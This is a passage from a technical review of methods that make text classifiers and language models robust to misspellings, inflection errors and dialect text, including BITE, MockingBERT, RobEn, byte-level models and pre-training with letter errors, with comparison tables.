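| Contractions | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Abbreviations | 0.378 | 0.270 |
| Colloquial variants | 0.425 | 0.350 |
| All questions | 0.375 | 0.362 |

Judging by the scores, each of these groups has about 40 questions, so the gain in historical spelling is six questions and the loss in contractions is seven. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Random segmentation lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 5.0 points on four ordinary benchmarks.

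Steger and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell partly because the model had also learned to write words in unusual tokens, while the tests scored answers in their usual tokens. A text classifier outputs a label, so it should avoid this loss of accuracy, especially if words are split randomly only during fine-tuning. None of these studies tested this prediction on misspelled text.

Splitting words closer to their morpheme boundaries also helps slightly. In *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces*, Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2022) raised RoBERTa's score on rare complex words by about a point without lowering its GLUE average.

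### Separating words from their endings

*Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) presents BITE, a method that handles grammatical endings before tokenisation. BITE replaces each inflected noun, verb and adjective with its base form, followed by a symbol for the inflection. *Jack jumped the hurdles* becomes `Jack`, `jump`, `VBD`, `the`, `hurdle`, `NNS`, where `VBD` marks the past tense and `NNS` a plural. WordPiece then tokenises the result as usual. If a writer leaves the *-ed* off *jumped*, the token `jump` stays the same.

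BERT needs only ordinary fine-tuning to use BITE. Tan and colleagues tested BITE on MNLI with a program that changes word endings until the model makes a mistake. The altered sentences resemble those of second-language speakers, but the results are a worst case because the program picks the changes that cause mistakes.

| | MNLI, clean | MNLI, altered | Other genres, clean | Other genres, altered |
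|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 83.4% | 58.7% | 83.6% | 59.8% |
| BITE and WordPiece | 83.0% | 76.1% | 83.5% | 76.6% |

BITE cut the loss from 24.7 points to 6.9. Splitting words into subwords may not have caused most of that loss. Tan and colleagues checked several inflected forms, including *danced*, *dancing* and *took*, and found that BERT's tokeniser keeps each one whole, so many of the altered words were probably familiar single tokens in the wrong grammatical place. BITE keeps the base word's token constant, which helps whether or not the tokeniser would have split the word.

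An alternative was to fine-tune the model for one more pass on altered sentences. Its accuracy was then 83.9% on altered MNLI sentences but only 75.8% in the other genres, so the benefit carried over poorly. The 83.9% is also suspicious because it is slightly higher than the same model's score on clean text, and a search for errors shouldn't raise accuracy.

In the paper's preprint, Tan and colleagues also measured BERT's perplexity, or how badly it predicts hidden tokens, on Singapore English forum posts and interviews with African American English speakers. After further training on standard English, BERT with BITE had about half the perplexity of ordinary BERT. However, BITE adds grammatical symbols that may be easy to guess, which would lower the average even if BERT understood the dialect no better. They did not test BITE on a labelled dialect task. BITE should also do little for *cofee*,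 which is misspelled but has no unusual ending.

### Replacing the vectors

A developer may not want to retrain a classifier that works well on clean text. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) leaves the classifier unchanged and replaces the tokeniser and its vector table with a small network that reads letters. At each letter, the network predicts whether a token ends there and, if so, which vector the classifier should receive.

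To train the network, Jezabek and Singh ran 64,000 sentences from books through the ordinary tokeniser and recorded the tokens' vectors. They then misspelled the sentences but kept the original vectors as the targets. The network can learn to turn *cofee* into a vector close to that of `coffee`, which no way of splitting the misspelled word into tokens could do.

They compared it with RobEn, a 2020 system that groups similar spellings and replaces every word in a group with the most frequent one. The table shows accuracy on clean reviews, then on misspelled ones. Each test used 500 texts, with up to ten words changed by one letter edit each.

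| | Long film reviews | Film-review sentences | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0% / 60.6% | 91.4% / 42.2% | 95.2% / 71.2% |
| BERT with MockingBERT | 86.8% / 70.6% | 86.2% / 57.0% | 95.2% / 88.6% |
| BERT with RobEn | 78.6% / 72.0% | 75.8% / 72.6% | 90.4% / 86.4% |

The misspelled words were chosen for their strong link to the right label, so ordinary typos should do less harm. On business reviews, MockingBERT recovered 17.4 of the 24 points that BERT lost. Both used the same classifier layers, so the recovered part of the loss came from the tokens and vectors fed into those layers. We can't tell from the test whether those vectors had been misleading or merely uninformative. On single sentences, which contain fewer other clues, even MockingBERT's accuracy was close to guessing.

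Reading letters was not enough by itself. When Jezabek and Singh trained the network without misspellings, accuracy on the misspelled long reviews was 56.4%, below ordinary BERT's 60.6%. Fine-tuning ordinary BERT on misspelled reviews gave 53.6%, so adding typos to the labelled data did not appear to help either. With 500 reviews, each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

### Correcting the spelling first

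RobEn is a form of *normalisation*, which converts non-standard spellings to standard ones before tokenisation. Of the methods in the table, it gave the best results on misspelled sentences, but its accuracy on clean sentences was 15.6 points lower than BERT's. Grouping similar spellings merges some different words. If *friend* and *fiend* shared a group, a tenant who called a landlord a *fiend* would appear to be calling them a *friend*. The corrector would add a positive word that the writer never used, much as BERT's tokeniser produces the token `superb` from *superbizarre*.

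A corrector that uses context should make fewer such mistakes, but it still has to output a single word. *Fom* could be *from* or *form*, and the classifier receives only the one the corrector picks. MockingBERT can instead produce a vector that reflects both possibilities. Normalisation works better when the original is certain. Emoji, unlike misspellings, have official names that can be looked up, and Aluguvelly recovered nearly all of ELECTRA's lost accuracy by turning emoji back into words.

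Even a correct substitution can remove useful evidence, such as the emphasis in *amazinggggg*.

### Reading characters or bytes

Encoders that process text as single characters or bytes don't use subword tokens, so they avoid this source of error. As described earlier, spelling errors reduced the performance of the character-level CANINE and the byte-level ByT5 less than that of comparable subword models.

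Byte-level tokenisers produce longer sequences. In *TokSuite*, 100 billion tokens covered about 471 gigabytes of text with Gemma 2's tokeniser but only 100 gigabytes with ByT5's byte-level one, so the same text takes 4.7 times as many tokens. Attention compares every token with every other, so that part of the computation grows about 22-fold. If an English word and its space take six bytes, a byte-level encoder limited to 512 tokens can process only about 85 words at a time. Some character-level encoders, including CANINE, reduce the computation by combining neighbouring characters before the main layers.

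Accuracy on standard English seems to suffer less than speed. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports scores for the 14 TokSuite models on ordinary benchmarks. ByT5 ranked tenth on analogies, with 0.782 against the best model's 0.823, and eleventh on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with 0.209 against 0.243. Each model was trained on the same number of tokens, so ByT5 was trained on far less text than most of the others, which could explain some or all of the gap.

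### Adding non-standard text to the training data

One simple remedy to try is training the model on more non-standard text. Srivastava and Chiang (2024) tested how much this helps by altering Wikipedia sentences in nine controlled ways. They trained BERT further on up to 26,415 altered sentences, then asked it to fill in one hidden word in each of 931 new sentences altered in the same way. The table shows the percentage of hidden tokens that BERT predicted correctly.

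| Change | No extra training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related consonants swapped (*boots* → *poodz*) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Every letter replaced by the next (*cpput*) | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Words cut at random | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Words cut into single letters | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| Pig Latin (*ootsbay*) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 23.1 |
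| Grammatical endings dropped (*boot*) | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Prefixes and suffixes exchanged (*nonsense* → *absense*) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| More specific words (*boot* → *buskin*) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Opposite words | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

Without extra training, BERT scored 58.8 on unaltered sentences. Increasing the training data from 2,641 to 26,415 sentences added about 20 points each for more specific words and exchanged affixes, but only 3.5 points for swapped consonants and 0.8 for replaced letters. Srivastava and Chiang conclude that BERT can learn new words and meanings from enough data, but that more data helps little with changes inside a token because BERT has no access to the letters.

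The conclusion fits Jezabek and Singh's test, where training on misspelled reviews failed, but the experiment may exaggerate the plateau for a text classifier. BERT apparently had to produce the altered word, often as several tokens, while a classifier only has to process it as input. Because the cuts were random, even a model with a perfect representation of the sentence couldn't reliably predict which cut had been made. Srivastava and Chiang also trained only the attention weights, so the token vectors, including those of `ood` and `pp`, couldn't adapt. Each figure comes from a single run.

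#### Continued pre-training for dialects

The results were better when noise came earlier, during further pre-training on unlabelled text. In August 2026, Srivastava and Chiang tested this in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* for dialects of German, Italian and Arabic, but not English. They trained Llama-2-7B further on web text in the standard languages, in some versions with random letter errors, random segmentation or other changes. They then froze the model and trained simple classifiers on its vectors, using only labelled text in the standard language. The table shows accuracy on dialect text for the four tasks that give each text one label.

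| | No further training | Clean text | Random segmentation | Letter errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, purpose of a request | 61.1% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 71.2% |
| Italian, purpose of a request | 70.4% | 74.1% | 72.7% | 76.5% |
| Arabic, topic | 73.9% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 77.6% |
| Arabic, sentiment | 54.5% | 59.1% | 59.4% | 59.3% |

Across all nine tasks and five kinds of further training, results improved in 43 of 45 comparisons. The average gain was 3.0 points on dialect and 0.79 on standard text. Much of the gain came from training on more German, Italian or Arabic text. In the four tasks above, training on clean text gave an average gain of 3.9 points and training on text with letter errors gave 6.2, so the errors added about 2.3.

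Training on random segmentation gave worse results than training on clean text in seven of the nine tasks. Unusual splits of correctly spelled words therefore helped little with dialect, where the letters change too. Training on letter errors gave the best result in six tasks. In those models, gains correlated (0.81) with increases in the similarity between the vectors of standard and dialect sentences, as one would expect if the models had learned to rely less on spelling.

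Before training with letter errors, the model classified the South Tyrolean *stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah* ("set an alarm for 10 in the morning") as a restaurant booking. Afterwards, it correctly identified the sentence as an alarm request. The further training corrected more predictions than it spoiled, except in a task that labels individual words. A smaller test with Qwen2-7B gave similar results, except for name recognition in German and Arabic. English dialects and smaller encoders may respond differently.

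### Comparing the options

The table lists the main results. The studies used different tasks and models, and some used misspellings chosen to cause errors, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable between rows.

| Remedy | What needs training | Non-standard text | Standard text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random segmentation, translation | The whole model | Up 1.6 to 2.3 BLEU | Up 0.5 to 1.5 BLEU |
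| Random segmentation, small language model | The whole model | Historical spelling up 15 points, contractions down 17 | Down 1.8 to 5.0 points |
| BITE | Fine-tuning only | 58.7% → 76.1% | 83.4% → 83.0% |
| MockingBERT, long film reviews | Only the replacement for the tokeniser | 60.6% → 70.6% | 88.0% → 86.8% |
| RobEn, long film reviews | Nothing in the encoder | 60.6% → 72.0% | 88.0% → 78.6% |
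| Byte-level model | The whole model | 4% relative loss from spelling and grammar errors, against an average of 11% | Somewhat below average, and much slower |
| Pre-training with letter errors, German requests | Further pre-training and a new classifier | 61.1% → 71.2% | 94.2% → 95.5% |

None of these studies measured calibration. A remedy could correct many labels without lowering the classifier's confidence in its remaining errors. The remedy also changes the logits, so a developer who uses temperature scaling would have to choose a new temperature. Removing merge residues, the other vocabulary change discussed earlier, takes little effort but had only a small effect.

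As with small vocabularies, the best choice depends on how many of the texts are misspelled. If a remedy loses $L$ points of accuracy on clean text and gains $G$ on misspelled text, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of misspelled texts exceeds $L/(L+G)$. On long film reviews, this threshold is 11% for MockingBERT and 45% for RobEn. For BITE on MNLI, it is about 2%, counting only texts with unusual word endings. All three thresholds are probably too low for ordinary use, because the tests used changes chosen to harm accuracy. Ordinary errors do less harm, so a remedy has less accuracy to recover.
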